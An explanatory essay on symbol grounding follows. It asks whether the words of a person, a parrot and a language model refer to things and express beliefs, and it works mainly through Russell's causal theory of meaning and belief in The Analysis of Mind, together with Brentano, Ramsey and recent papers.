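# Symbol grounding: whether words or images can refer to things and constitute beliefs

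## Marks, meaning, reference and belief

Symbol grounding is the connection between symbols, such as words and images, and the things they stand for. Physically, a word is a noise or a patch of ink, and nothing in the noise or the ink connects it to one thing in the world rather than another. Something else has to supply the connection, and philosophers disagree about what. The disagreement once concerned people and animals, but it now also concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce fluent sentences about trams and cities after training largely on text.

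Suppose a Londoner, a parrot and a language model each produce the sentence "a tram is coming". The Londoner is at a tram stop, hears the rails hum, looks up and says it to a friend. The parrot lives in the flat above the stop and says it because its owner says it every morning on the way out. The model is text-only, meaning that it was trained on text without images, sensors or action, and it outputs the sentence in reply to a user's message. The words are the same each time, so what differs between the three cases?

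The natural reply is that only the Londoner means it. That may be right, but it packs together several claims that need separate evidence. There are at least three questions to ask about each case:

1. Do the words refer? Does "tram", on this occasion, stand for trams?
2. Do the system's internal states represent anything? Is there some state of the Londoner's brain, the parrot's brain or the model's network that stands for a tram, or for a tram's approach?
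3. Does the system believe what it outputs?

### How the answers can differ

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose trails happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a logic student called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved the theorem, but his mistake is about Peano. The ants have said nothing about anyone, and if an onlooker reads the trail as a sentence, that reading comes from the onlooker. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the trail or the message. They set aside whether the model *itself* refers to Peano, as a person does.

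Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish reference by agents from reference by particular inscriptions. An agent may well need beliefs and desires in order to refer, but they argue that an inscription does not. In their example, a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it by accident. The photocopier has no beliefs about Shakespeare, but the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because the copy descends in the right way from an inscription by someone who was writing about him.

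The parrot above the tram stop is a similar case. It copied the word "tram" from its owner, so if the photocopied word refers, the parrot's word seems to refer too. But if the parrot only mimics, its word doesn't express a belief. The bird would make the same sound if the tram rails had been removed, and it neither expects a tram nor acts differently after speaking.

One could deny that the parrot's words refer by insisting that a word refers only when its producer intends it to. The parrot would then fail at both reference and belief, but so would the photocopier, and an accidental copy of a biography would no longer be about its subject. That is a real drawback, though some may accept it.

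The philosopher Robert Brandom often discusses a parrot trained to say "that's red" in front of red things, and he compares it to a thermostat that beeps below a certain temperature. *What Frege asked Alex the parrot* (Nelson, 2019) explains why Brandom denies that such a bird has the concept of red: it does not treat "that's red" as ruling out "that's green", or as following from "that's scarlet". If the Croydon parrot were trained to squawk its sentence only when the rails hum, something inside the bird would vary with the approach of trams, which gives at least some reason to say that an internal state represents them. By Brandom's standard the bird would still have no concept of a tram, and so presumably no belief about one. Showing that the bird's words refer and that its internal states represent things would therefore not settle whether it has beliefs.

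The example has to stipulate a mimic because it is less clear whether real parrots only mimic. Nelson argues that Alex, a grey parrot whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied for thirty years, met Brandom's own standard. Alex could answer "how many?" about a group of objects, which requires grasping what is being counted as well as the number. The evidence from pet birds is mixed. In *Name use by companion parrots*, Benedict, Groiss and colleagues (2026) collected owners' reports of the words that 884 parrots used, and judged that 88 birds had applied names to the right person or animal. Many others misused names in a way that looks like copying, for instance by greeting a visitor with "Hi" and the bird's own name. Owners are more likely to notice and report utterances that seem to make sense.

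Researchers are also studying whether language models have beliefs. On one philosophical view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it acts rationally on them predicts its actions well enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether crediting a model with a degree of belief helps an observer predict its answers to new prompts.

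### Some terms

A few terms recur in all of these debates, and writers do not always use them alike. Here they have the following senses.

- A sign is a word, image or other item considered as standing for something. The letters t-r-a-m, considered only as shapes, are a bare mark; read as English, they are a sign.
- Reference is the relation between a sign and the thing or kind of thing it stands for. "Croydon" refers to a place in south London.
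- Content is what someone believes, as opposed to the believing of it, and also what an internal state represents as being so. The content of the Londoner's belief is that a tram is coming.
- An attitude is a stance that someone takes towards a content. The Londoner believes that a tram is coming, while a friend who is late merely hopes so.
- A truth condition is what has to be the case for a sentence or belief to be true. The Londoner's sentence is true if and only if a tram is approaching that stop at that time.
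- Aboutness, which philosophers call intentionality, is the property of being directed at or standing for something. A memory of last night's tram is about that tram.

The difference between a sign and a bare sound is subtle. Russell (1921), in *The Analysis of Mind*, describes someone who hears a noise in the street and says "tram". If the person says it aloud, both the noise and the word are sounds, and both are part of the belief. But the fact that makes the belief true includes the noise itself and only the meaning of the word.

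Reference is also distinct from content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* gives the case of Ava, who sees the planet Hesperus and believes that it is shining. She does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she thinks "Phosphorus" names a different planet, though both names refer to the same planet. So explaining how a name comes to refer to a planet is not enough to explain what Ava believes.

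A person can take different attitudes toward the same content. Russell's example is an egg for breakfast, which a person may expect, remember, wonder about, hope for, dread or simply picture while falling asleep. Someone who found the content "a tram is coming" inside a machine would still have to show that the machine believed it, which raises the separate problem of what belief requires beyond content.

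Truth conditions raise a separate difficulty for the text-only model. "A tram is coming" needs a place and a time. The Londoner's situation supplies both, but it is less obvious what supplies them for a sentence that a program outputs in a data centre. The word "tram" might therefore refer to trams even though no fact about any particular street would make the sentence true or false. Lederman and Mahowald describe a more extreme case, a program that copies single words at random from human texts. On their account, each copied word keeps its meaning, and a copied name such as "Shakespeare" still refers. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is a fluke, and they deny that it is a sentence.

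### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion of aboutness, or intentionality, starts with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). The word "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere* and suggests a mind aimed at an object as a bow is aimed at a target. It has little to do with intending to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three theses in Brentano's text. First, mental states are directed at things other than themselves. For example, whoever loves, loves something, and whoever judges affirms or denies something. Second, the objects of these states have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence". Third, intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have it and nothing else does.

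Scholars still dispute whether "inexistence" means that the object exists in the mind, that it need not exist at all, or both. The second reading captures something odd about mental states. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if Caesar exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, and a commuter can wait for a tram that the company has cancelled. This puzzled Brentano. In an appendix of 1911, he observed that an ordinary relation needs both of its terms to exist, whereas thinking of something needs only the thinker, and he suggested calling thinking "quasi-relational". Any theory of what connects a thought to trams therefore has to allow for thoughts about trams that do not exist.

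Things that do exist pose a puzzle too. Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a socialist, though she has never seen him in person. Her belief is a state inside her, but it would not be the same belief if it were not about Jospin, who may be hundreds of miles away. How can a state inside her depend on someone so far away? The same question arises about how a pattern of numbers in a computer could refer to a tram in Croydon.

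Brentano's claim that only mental states have intentionality is the part of his view that bears most directly on machines. If he was right, showing that a state of a network is about trams also shows that the network has a mental state, though not necessarily a belief. Those who reject the claim (Russell quotes Brentano's passage to reject it) can accept that a machine's state represents a tram without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

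### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A program first cuts the text into these tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with many dimensions. Training tends to place tokens that occur in similar surroundings, such as "coffee" and "tea", close together. A stack of layers then adjusts the vectors to their context. In each layer, attention scores how relevant the other available tokens are to a given token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A small network then processes each token's vector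 separately. As a result, "bank" has one vector in a sentence about withdrawing money and another in a sentence about a swimmer by a river. The model uses the final vectors to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

All of this depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input. They start out random. During pretraining, the model receives stretches of human text and has to predict each next token from the ones before it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

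Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i in the text, k is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account, and Θ is the set of model parameters. The sum rises as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. If the text reads "The cat is on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a low probability, training shifts the parameters slightly so that "mat" would get a higher probability next time. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, which makes training possible on an enormous scale. SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens.

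Pretraining rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true or useful, so developers train the model further. They usually start with examples of instructions and good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then rank several replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to score replies in line with those rankings, and developers train the language model to produce replies that score well. Sometimes another AI model does the ranking instead. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an objective check, so that the reward depends on correctness rather than preference.

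The fact that this description doesn't mention trams doesn't show that nothing in the model could represent one. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the Redescription Fallacy. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. To conclude that a model represents nothing because it only predicts tokens, one needs a further argument that a system of that kind *cannot* represent anything. Identifying the fallacy doesn't show that the model does represent trams.

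Many systems in use in 2026 are also more than text-only models. Van Duijn and colleagues note that people now use "large language model" both for systems that handle only language and for systems that also process images, computer code and commands to other software. Developers wrap the model in a program, called a harness, that can call a search engine or run code and return the results to the model. Some models learn from recorded sequences of robot actions. If such a system is connected to a camera above the Croydon stop, or to the tram operator's live departure data, its output "a tram is coming" may depend on whether a tram is coming. An argument that assumes the model has only ever received text does not, as it stands, apply to that system. Defenders of the argument might reply that a camera only delivers more numbers to the network, but they would need to argue that separately.

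## How words and images get their meaning, according to Russell

Brentano treated a thought's direction towards its object as a basic feature of minds, which nothing simpler could explain. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Bertrand Russell says that he too had believed "until very lately" that mental states essentially refer to objects, with pleasure and pain as possible exceptions. He admits that giving up this belief made his task harder, because he now had to say what the connection between a thought and its object consists of.

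Russell started from an analysis by Alexius Meinong, Brentano's Austrian successor. According to Meinong, when someone thinks of St Paul's Cathedral, there are three elements: a mental act, which is the same whatever they think of; a content, the particular mental event that makes this a thought of St Paul's; and an object, the cathedral itself. Russell rejected the act because he could not find it by observation and saw no theoretical need for it. The words "I think" imply that a person has to carry out each thought, but Russell preferred "it thinks in me", on the model of "it rains here".

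Russell kept the distinction between a thought's content and its object but denied that the relation between them is simple and direct. When you think of St Paul's, you may have an image of it in your head, or just the name. You also believe, perhaps dimly, that what you have in mind is connected with what you would see if you went there, with how the walls would feel, and with Christopher Wren. According to Russell, the thought's reference to the cathedral consists largely in these beliefs. In pure imagination you can have a very similar thought without them, and then it has a content but no object.

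This can't fully explain aboutness, since a belief about Wren is itself about something. Russell called these remarks preliminary, and in his later lecture on words and meaning he looked for a causal explanation instead.

### The first version

Griffin (2020) explains in *Russell's Use Theory of Meaning* that in 1903 Russell took a proposition to be a complex containing the things it is about. The meaning of a name was roughly the thing it contributed to the proposition, and one had to be acquainted with that thing to understand the name. Ludwig Wittgenstein's criticisms in 1913 undermined a later version of this view, and Russell worked on a replacement while in prison in 1918. The result was "On Propositions" (1919), in which propositions consist of words or images that represent things. This view needs an account of what makes an image an image of Napoleon, since the proposition no longer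 contains Napoleon himself.

Russell first explained the meaning of images through recognition. Pincock (2006), in *Richard Semon and Russell's Analysis of Mind*, quotes his definition, on which an object is the prototype of an image, and so its meaning, if in the presence of the object we can recognise it as what we had an image "of". This explains little, because recognising an object as what the image was of presupposes that the image was of that object. As Pincock points out, Russell's 1919 paper leaves it unclear what makes an image an image of one object rather than another. On that paper's account, an image represents dogs in general simply because the thinker intends it to.

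Russell found what he needed for his new definition of meaning in the work of Richard Semon, a German biologist whose theory of memory almost everyone had rejected. According to Pincock, Russell encountered Semon's work in the summer of 1919. Adolf Wohlgemuth, an experimental psychologist in London, had heard Russell lecture on memory that May and later lent him Semon's two books. Russell published the definition in the journal *Mind* in October 1920 and again in *The Analysis of Mind*.

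### Mnemic causation

The idea that Russell took from Semon is mnemic causation, in which past experience is part of the cause of what happens now. One of Russell's examples is the smell of peat smoke, which may remind you of an earlier occasion when you smelt it. The smoke cannot be the whole cause, because it would not bring back that occasion for someone who was not there. Russell gives such laws the form:

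A, B, C, … in the past, together with X now, cause Y now.

Here X is the smoke, Y is the recollection, and A, B and C are the earlier experiences. The effects of words fit the same pattern. If you tell an Englishman that he has a smudge on his nose, he will wipe it off, but a Frenchman who knows no English will not. Both men hear the same sound, but they respond differently because of what each has learned.

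Association is a special case of Russell's general law that if a complex stimulus has once caused a complex reaction in an organism, part of the stimulus will later tend to cause the whole reaction. A burnt child fears fire because the sight of fire was part of an episode that included the pain.

Semon explained how past events can still have effects by proposing that experience leaves a lasting physical change in the body, which he called an engram. Russell accepted something like this as a working hypothesis, but he thought the evidence inconclusive and left open the possibility that past events are directly part of the cause. Pincock argues against the philosopher Sven Bernecker, who he says takes this possibility to be Russell's actual theory. The text supports Pincock, because Russell writes that he thinks the idea possible but not likely, and in his last lecture he calls it probable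 that mnemic causation derives from ordinary physical causation. Russell's definition of meaning works either way, because it requires only that past experience make a regular difference to present reactions.

### The definition and the child in the street

With mnemic causation in hand, Russell could define meaning by effects:

*A word or image means an object when, through past association, it has the same effects as the object would have, or very nearly the same.*

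Russell's main illustration uses the word "motor", which then meant a car. You are crossing a London street with a child and say, "Look out, there's a motor coming." The child knows every word except "motor" and becomes anxious and unsure, so you point and say, "There, that's a motor." The child now hears the word while seeing the car, in a situation that calls for getting out of the way. Later, the word is only one part of that situation, but it tends to cause the same reaction as the whole situation. So the child jumps aside on hearing "motor", as it would on seeing one.

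The word has acquired some of the car's effects by association, but not all of them. It can make you leap aside, but it "cannot break your bones". Russell explains the difference by separating movements that depend on the special properties of nervous tissue from merely mechanical ones. Being knocked down by a car is mechanical, since it can happen whatever you have learned. Only effects that run through the nervous system and depend on past experience count towards meaning.

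Even with this restriction, "very nearly the same" overstates the similarity. The child may at first apply "motor" to trains and steam-rollers too, and for a long time the word may call up the scene in which it was learned, which an actual car need not do. Russell says only that the child "roughly" understands the word. The definition faces a serious difficulty because it is unclear whether association can narrow the meaning down to cars rather than some other part of the scene.

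### Six ways of understanding a word

Russell says that a person can understand a word without being able to state its meaning, just as a planet can follow Kepler's laws without knowing them. In his account, people understand a word actively when suitable circumstances make them use it, and passively when hearing it makes them behave suitably. Dogs often have only passive understanding. He compares understanding a language to understanding cricket because both are matters of habit.

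Russell held that a word's use comes first and that observers work out its meaning from that use afterwards. Griffin considers this a striking anticipation of Wittgenstein's later and more famous view that a word's meaning is its use in the language, and cites evidence that Wittgenstein had read *The Analysis of Mind* closely. But Russell, unlike Wittgenstein, used "meaning" for a relation between a word and something in the world. His remarks about use concern what it takes to understand the word.

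Russell distinguishes six ways in which people understand or use words:

1. They use the word properly on suitable occasions.
2. They act appropriately when they hear it.
3. They associate it with another word, perhaps in another language, which has the appropriate effect on behaviour.
4. While first learning it, they associate it with an object that it means, or with a representative of the various objects that it means.
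5. They use it to describe or recall a memory image.
6. They use it to describe or create an image of something imagined.

The street scene illustrates several of these. An absent-minded English friend who hears the warning glances round and jumps, and Russell thinks no idea has to come between the sound and the jump. A Frenchman who knows a little English first says to himself something like "Ah, oui, une automobile!", then responds to the French word as the Englishman does to the English one. The child needs someone to point out the car.

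So far this is close to behaviourism, the school of psychology led by the American John B. Watson, which studied only observable behaviour. Russell thought that behaviourism could handle the first four ways but not memory and imagination. Suppose the child later tells someone about the car. The word is the same, but the listener doesn't look round for the car or jump aside. According to Russell, a child who really remembers the incident pictures it and chooses words to fit the picture, and a listener who really takes in the story forms a similar picture. Russell and Watson disagreed about whether images exist at all. *Russell's Analysis of Mind* (Najjar, 1972) quotes Russell's example from "On Propositions" of shutting your eyes and visualising a friend in the empty chair opposite. Russell suggested that if Watson could not do this, he was wrong to conclude that nobody could.

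### Telescoping and the "mere counters"

But people often tell and follow stories without picturing anything. A child may repeat the story of the car the way someone can recite a poem by heart without remembering learning it. At first, Russell says that the essence of a story's meaning is the possibility of a memory image in the teller and an imagined one in the listener. Without that possibility, he says, the words are "mere counters", which could have a meaning but have none at that moment.

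Russell then concedes that this may be somewhat overstated, because words alone can produce suitable emotions and behaviour. He explains this by what he calls a telescoped process. If A causes B and B causes C, then in time A will come to cause C directly. At first the word "motor" calls up an image of a car, and the image makes the listener uneasy. After enough repetitions, the word alone makes the listener uneasy. Similarly, someone who put a stranger's appearance into words at the time can later describe it correctly without an image of the face. As words become more familiar, more of our thinking goes on in words alone.

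Russell also weakens his own case for images when he discusses one of Watson's examples. A child who has learned to put toys in a box calls out "box" when its arms are full and no box is there. Watson attributes this to habit. Russell objects that the habit was to say the word when the box was present, but he still explains the example by habit. Full arms have often come shortly before the box, and the box shortly before the word, so full arms can come to cause the word directly. Russell concludes that habit could in theory explain the use of words in the absence of their objects without any images. He therefore believes in images because people seem to observe them in themselves, not because he thinks speech would be impossible without them.

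### Likeness, generality and vagueness

Images, unlike words, usually resemble what they mean. An image of St Paul's looks something like St Paul's, but the word "dog" is nothing like a dog. Russell therefore says that an image gets its meaning from both likeness and association, while words, with a few exceptions, get theirs from association alone. He thought that an image with no prototype would have no meaning. One can dispute whether likeness helps connect an image with its object, and Russell himself attributes much of the connection to association.

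One reason is that images tend to be vague. Your image of a friend's face, for example, is probably a compromise between many occasions, so it has no single original. Russell therefore looks at what an image does. An indistinct image of a dog means dogs in general if it has the associations that all dogs would have, and none that belong to a particular dog or breed. It means spaniels if it has all the associations appropriate to spaniels and no others, and it means one particular dog if it has that dog's associations, however poor the likeness.

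Russell applies the same test to words. A word is general when its effects are those shared by all objects of some kind, so generality comes in degrees. If two objects are alike enough to have the same effects on someone, no word or image can mean one rather than the other. This fits poorly with Pincock's account of the theory. On that account, my image of Desdemona is of her, and not of an identical twin I have never met, because it derives from my past experiences of her. Russell's definition mentions the past, but it identifies the object by matching effects, and the twin would presumably have the same effects on me.

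The word "entity" is so general that it applies to everything. Since there are no discoverable effects that all things have in common, the word should have no effects of this kind, and so no meaning. Russell jokes that in practice such words do have *verbal* associations, and that learning these "constitutes the study of metaphysics". But links to other words are not effects that entities themselves would have, so on a strict reading of his definition, "entity" still has no meaning.

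Russell's next lecture distinguishes the general from the vague. The name "Smith" applies to many men, but to each as an individual, whereas "man" is general. Russell is inclined to think that the difference lies only in the speaker's knowledge that no single individual is represented. This reintroduces a belief into an account that was supposed to explain meaning through causes and effects alone.

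### Theoretical and practical understanding

In his lecture on words, Russell distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Theoretical understanding of a word requires only the ability to associate it correctly with other words, while practical understanding requires associating it with bodily movements other than speech. Someone who has read a lot about sailing might have a good theoretical understanding of "halyard" but very little practical understanding. They would know that a halyard is a rope that runs up the mast and that sailors use it to hoist a sail, but on an actual boat they would reach for the wrong rope.

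This is hard to reconcile with the remark about mere counters. If correct links between words are enough for one kind of understanding, a person might understand a story even though, by that remark, its words have no meaning at the moment. The difficulty would have arisen for Watson if he really could not visualise, and it would be strange to conclude that his words meant nothing whenever he described his holidays.

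The conflict is partly one of scope, since the remark about counters concerns only words used in stories and Russell half withdrew it. Telescoping also resolves part of it, because it is reasonable to say that a speaker's words have kept their meaning if they once worked through images and now work without them. But telescoping cannot explain how words that never had any connection with images or objects could have meaning. Russell seems not to have had such words in mind, since he says that imagery seems always to play a very important part when people first learn a language. Elsewhere he allows that intelligent speech could exist as a mere habit of movement, without images.

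Russell imagines a machine built to say "There is a dog" whenever it smells one. He uses it to argue that correct speech is no better evidence of mental content than any other useful movement, but he does not say whether the machine's words mean anything. By his definition they apparently do not, because the connection between dogs and the sentence comes from the builder rather than the machine's past. There is also no sign that hearing "dog" would affect the machine as a dog does. The machine has a link from things to words but no links among words, while the reader who has never been on a boat has the reverse.

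Russell's text suggests that a speaker who had only links among words could have theoretical understanding. But the speaker's words would not mean objects by Russell's definition unless they also had effects that the objects would have. Much depends on what makes an association between words *correct*. Russell says that people use a word correctly when it affects the average hearer in the way they intend, and the average hearer of "motor" has seen cars and jumped out of their way.

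## Russell's argument that a belief needs meaningful parts

After explaining how words and images get their meaning, Russell asks in his next lectures how they can make up beliefs. Understanding a word like "tram" is different from believing something, because a belief is true or false and a single word is neither. He argues that a belief is about the world only because some of its parts mean something.

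### Believing, content and objective

Russell distinguishes three elements in a belief. Suppose you believe that Caesar crossed the Rubicon.

- The believing is a feeling that you have towards what you believe. It is the same feeling whether you believe that Caesar crossed the Rubicon or that two and two are four.
- The content is what you believe. It consists of words or images that are in your mind now.
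- The objective is the fact that makes the belief true or false, which here is Caesar's crossing of the river in 49 BC.

Russell calls the relation between a belief and its objective "objective reference".

Russell argues that when you believe that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, what you believe is something in your mind. It can't be the crossing itself, which was never in your mind and ended long ago, while your believing is happening now.

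Russell had earlier tried to do without mental contents. His propositions of 1903 contained the things they were about, and the true ones were facts, as Alford-Duguid and Amijee explain in *Russell on Propositions*. This left false beliefs without an object, because if Desdemona doesn't love Cassio, there is no such thing as Desdemona's love for Cassio. He then tried treating belief as a relation between the believer and several separate things, here Desdemona, loving and Cassio. But the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona involves the same things, and Russell never finished working out how the two beliefs differ.

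Russell's 1921 theory avoids both problems. A false belief has a content in the believer's mind, whatever happened outside it. The content also has its own order, so "Plato preceded Aristotle" and "Aristotle preceded Plato" are different contents despite having the same constituents.

In Russell's view, a knower is no more united with the thing known than a signpost is with the town it points to. He thinks the worry that people are cut off from Caesar himself if they only ever have words and images in mind rests on a mistaken ideal of knowledge, in which the knower and the thing known somehow become one.

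### The argument in steps

Russell states the argument in two sentences. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Objective reference is essential to belief.
2. A belief's objective reference derives from the meanings of the words or images in its content.
3. Sensations, including the sounds and shapes of words, have meaning only through associations.
4. Therefore, sensations without such associations cannot make up a belief on their own.

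Russell cautiously says that objective reference is "in general, in some way derivative" from meaning, which is the derivative-reference thesis. His evidence is that anyone who knows what the three words in "Caesar conquered Gaul" mean knows all there is to know about what fact would make the sentence true. People also understand sentences they have never met before. Russell's example is a sentence saying that the inhabitants of the Andaman Islands habitually eat stewed hippopotamus for dinner. It would be hard to explain how people understand such a sentence if its meaning did not come from its words and their arrangement.

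This is good evidence about sentences but weaker evidence about beliefs, because some beliefs may not consist of anything like words or images. Frank Ramsey gives a possible counterexample in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), a debate about the analysis of belief. A chicken stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We can say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it behaves in a way that is useful if and only if they are poisonous. That belief would have a truth condition but no signs among its parts.

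Russell describes a similar case, a pigeon that kept running to the edge of a mirror to attack the bird it had seen there. He says the pigeon's expectation deserved to be called a belief, though the pigeon had no words for it. He could say that the pigeon had images, but it is less clear that the chicken needs any. Ramsey set the chicken's kind of belief aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words, images or other symbols. Russell's argument is safest with the same restriction, and it still covers someone or something that produces a sentence and seems to believe it.

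### What the noise of the tram contributes

When you hear a noise in the street and say to yourself "tram", the noise and the word both belong to the content of your belief. Russell says that "is" in "that is a tram" expresses the relation between them. The belief affects what you do, since you hurry if you want the tram and stop hurrying if you want a bus.

Only the noise is part of both the belief and the fact that makes it true, because the noise would come from a tram even if you had said nothing or had spoken Polish. Russell says the noise occurs "in its own right", while the word occurs as a symbol. The derivative-reference thesis therefore applies only to the parts of a belief that are signs.

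Russell doesn't explain in detail why the parts of a belief can't all occur in their own right, without standing for anything, but there is a good reason. Suppose a content consisted of two sounds, one louder than the other, and neither stood for anything. The only fact that could make it true is that one sound is louder than the other, and that fact is the content itself. The content could never be false, so having it would mean hearing the sounds rather than holding an opinion about them.

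The argument allows creatures without words to have beliefs. Russell says in his last lecture that when you see a familiar person, the sensation is a sign of that person, much as a memory-image is a sign of what you remember. For someone who lives beside a tram line, the noise alone might become a sign of a tram.

### From the meanings of words to a fact

Russell says that a proposition's objective reference is a function, in the mathematical sense, of the meanings of its words. By a proposition he means roughly the content of an actual or possible belief. For the simplest propositions, which contain one word for a relation and no "not", he gives a procedure. Replace each name with the thing it means, and replace the relation word with that relation between the things. If the result is a fact, the proposition is true, and otherwise it is false. Writing m(x) for the meaning of x:

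"a R b" is true if and only if m(a) stands in the relation m(R) to m(b).

In the sentence "Socrates precedes Plato", "Socrates" means the man Socrates, "Plato" means the man Plato, and "precedes" means the relation of coming before in time. Replacing the words with their meanings gives a fact, since Socrates did come before Plato, so the sentence is true. "Plato precedes Socrates" is false because the same three meanings in that order do not give a fact.

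The sentence has a slightly different structure from the fact, because the sentence has three words in a row, while the fact has two men and a relation between them. Mental images can match facts more closely. If you remember a room with the window to the left of the door, your image of the window is to the left of your image of the door, so the same relation holds in the image and in the room.

Russell reverses the conditions for "Socrates does not precede Plato". Removing the "not" and carrying out the replacement as before produces a fact, so the negative sentence is false. By the same steps, "Plato does not precede Socrates" is true. Images have no equivalent of "not". You can picture the window to the right of the door, and you can disbelieve a picture of it on the left, but you can't picture its merely not being on the left.

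In this procedure "not" reverses the result and doesn't stand for any thing. Ramsey argued that it could not be a name. If it were, "not-not-p" would be about whatever "not" named, and so would differ in meaning from "p". He suggested that people could instead deny a sentence by writing it upside down, and denying it twice would then restore the original. Russell's associative definition of meaning doesn't easily account for "not", because there is no object whose effects the word could share. Ramsey proposed instead that "not" has its significance because believing "not-p" and disbelieving "p" have many of the same causes and effects, though he wished he could define these causes and effects more precisely. The derivative-reference thesis can allow for such words, since Russell requires only that "all or some" of a belief's constituents have meaning.

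The replacement procedure would work equally well if words got their meaning from something other than association. One can therefore reject Russell's account of meaning and keep his account of how sentences inherit their reference from words. *Russell's 1919 "Neutral Monist" Conversion?* describes his 1919 theory as logical atomism, his earlier philosophy of facts and their structure, "dressed up as psychology", and the procedure fits that description.

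### Pointing towards and away from facts

Russell finds it "a very singular thing" that meaning gives rise to reference that is either true or false, since meaning itself is single. The word "Socrates" means Socrates, and it can't mean him truly or falsely.

The way words combine explains how a sentence can be true or false. Each word stands for one thing, but the order of the words doesn't affect those things. You can write "Plato precedes Socrates" whichever of them lived first, so the arrangement may or may not match the facts.

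Russell describes truth and falsehood with a metaphor he credits to Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a true belief points towards a fact and a false belief points away from it. Suppose today is Tuesday, and one man believes it is Tuesday while another believes it is not. The same fact makes the first belief true and the second false, so both beliefs have the same objective but point in opposite directions. Russell needs two directions because facts, unlike beliefs, are not true or false.

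This has the inconvenient result that you can't say which way a belief points until you know whether it is true. Russell therefore rephrases the account so that someone can know what "today is Tuesday" means without knowing what day it is. Its meaning consists in pointing towards the fact that today is Tuesday, if that is a fact, or away from the fact that today isn't Tuesday, if that is a fact.

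Ramsey objected to treating a belief as a relation to a single fact. In his example from perception, someone says that a friend perceives that the knife is to the left of the book, when it is actually on the right. The statement is false, but it means the same thing it would mean if it were true. So it can't mean that the friend is related to the fact that the knife is on the left, because there is no such fact. Ramsey thought that Russell's two directions of pointing did not avoid this difficulty.

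Russell's rephrased version partly answers the objection, because the wording stays the same wherever the knife is. But Ramsey's conclusion is close to the derivative-reference thesis. He held that a belief relates the believer to many objects, such as the knife, the book and the relation between them, and suggested that this might result from simpler relations between parts of the belief and each object. He also accepted that the meaning of a sentence must result from the meanings of its words. His objection counts against the metaphor of pointing but only slightly weakens Russell's argument.

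### Whether the argument is circular

According to the derivative-reference thesis, beliefs get their reference from the meanings of words and images. This explanation would be circular if those meanings depended on beliefs, and Russell suggests in two places that they do.

Russell's opening lecture explains a thought's reference to St Paul's largely by beliefs about what the thought is connected with, but those beliefs have reference too. He says that awareness of these connections constitutes your feeling that the thought has an object, so he could be explaining only why it *seems* to have one. But he also denies that thoughts in pure imagination have objects, which counts against this reading. It is simpler to set these preliminary remarks aside, because his later definition of meaning doesn't mention beliefs.

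Memory is harder to deal with. Russell says that when you remember something, the memory-belief gives the image its "meaning" by making you feel that the image points to something in the past. But under the derivative-reference thesis, if you remember your breakfast, your belief refers to the breakfast because the image means the breakfast, so the image can't mean the breakfast only because you have that belief. Russell raises this problem himself when he introduces the thesis, and concedes that belief might seem more primitive than the meaning of images, at least in memory.

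The circle disappears if the two parts of the memory play different roles. Russell analyses a memory into an image and a feeling, which he puts into words as "this happened". The feeling is a sensation or group of sensations, not a second belief with its own content. The image already resembles the breakfast and was caused by it, so resemblance and causation can connect the two, while the feeling presents the breakfast as past. *Russell on Memory* supports this reading by interpreting the 1921 theory as an early form of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, based on a causal theory of representation.

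But this solution makes a belief's objective reference depend on the kind of feeling as well as on the meanings of its parts. According to Russell, an expectation that it will rain and a memory that it was raining can have the same images of rain as their content and differ only in the feeling. Different facts would make these two beliefs true.

The argument still holds in this weaker form, which requires only that a belief could not have objective reference unless some of its parts had meaning. For example, a feeling of pastness would not be about breakfast without an image or word to go with it. But the argument depends on explaining meaning without appeal to belief, so it may be circular if the causal account of meaning fails.

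### The feeling of belief

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives only a necessary condition for belief. The sentences "Suppose there were an escaped tiger coming along the street" and "There is an escaped tiger coming along the street" may call up the same images, but only the second is likely to make you run. Russell considers two ways of explaining the difference without appealing to a special feeling, and rejects both.

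One account of belief says that you believe a content when it causes you to act. In his earlier lectures on logical atomism, Russell attributed a view of this kind to the American pragmatists William James and John Dewey. In 1921 he discusses a version in which people believe whatever causes them to make voluntary movements. He admits that it is harder to refute than it looks. For example, you believe that Charles I was executed, but most of the time this is only a readiness to believe it when the subject comes up. When it does, in an examination or an argument, you write or speak, which involves movement.

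You can go over some history in your head and believe it without moving at all. Russell grants that any belief might affect what you do. He imagines that he has accepted an invitation to become King of Georgia and is buying a third-class ticket there when he remembers Charles I's execution and changes his mind. He thinks such occasions are too rare to be what the belief consists in.

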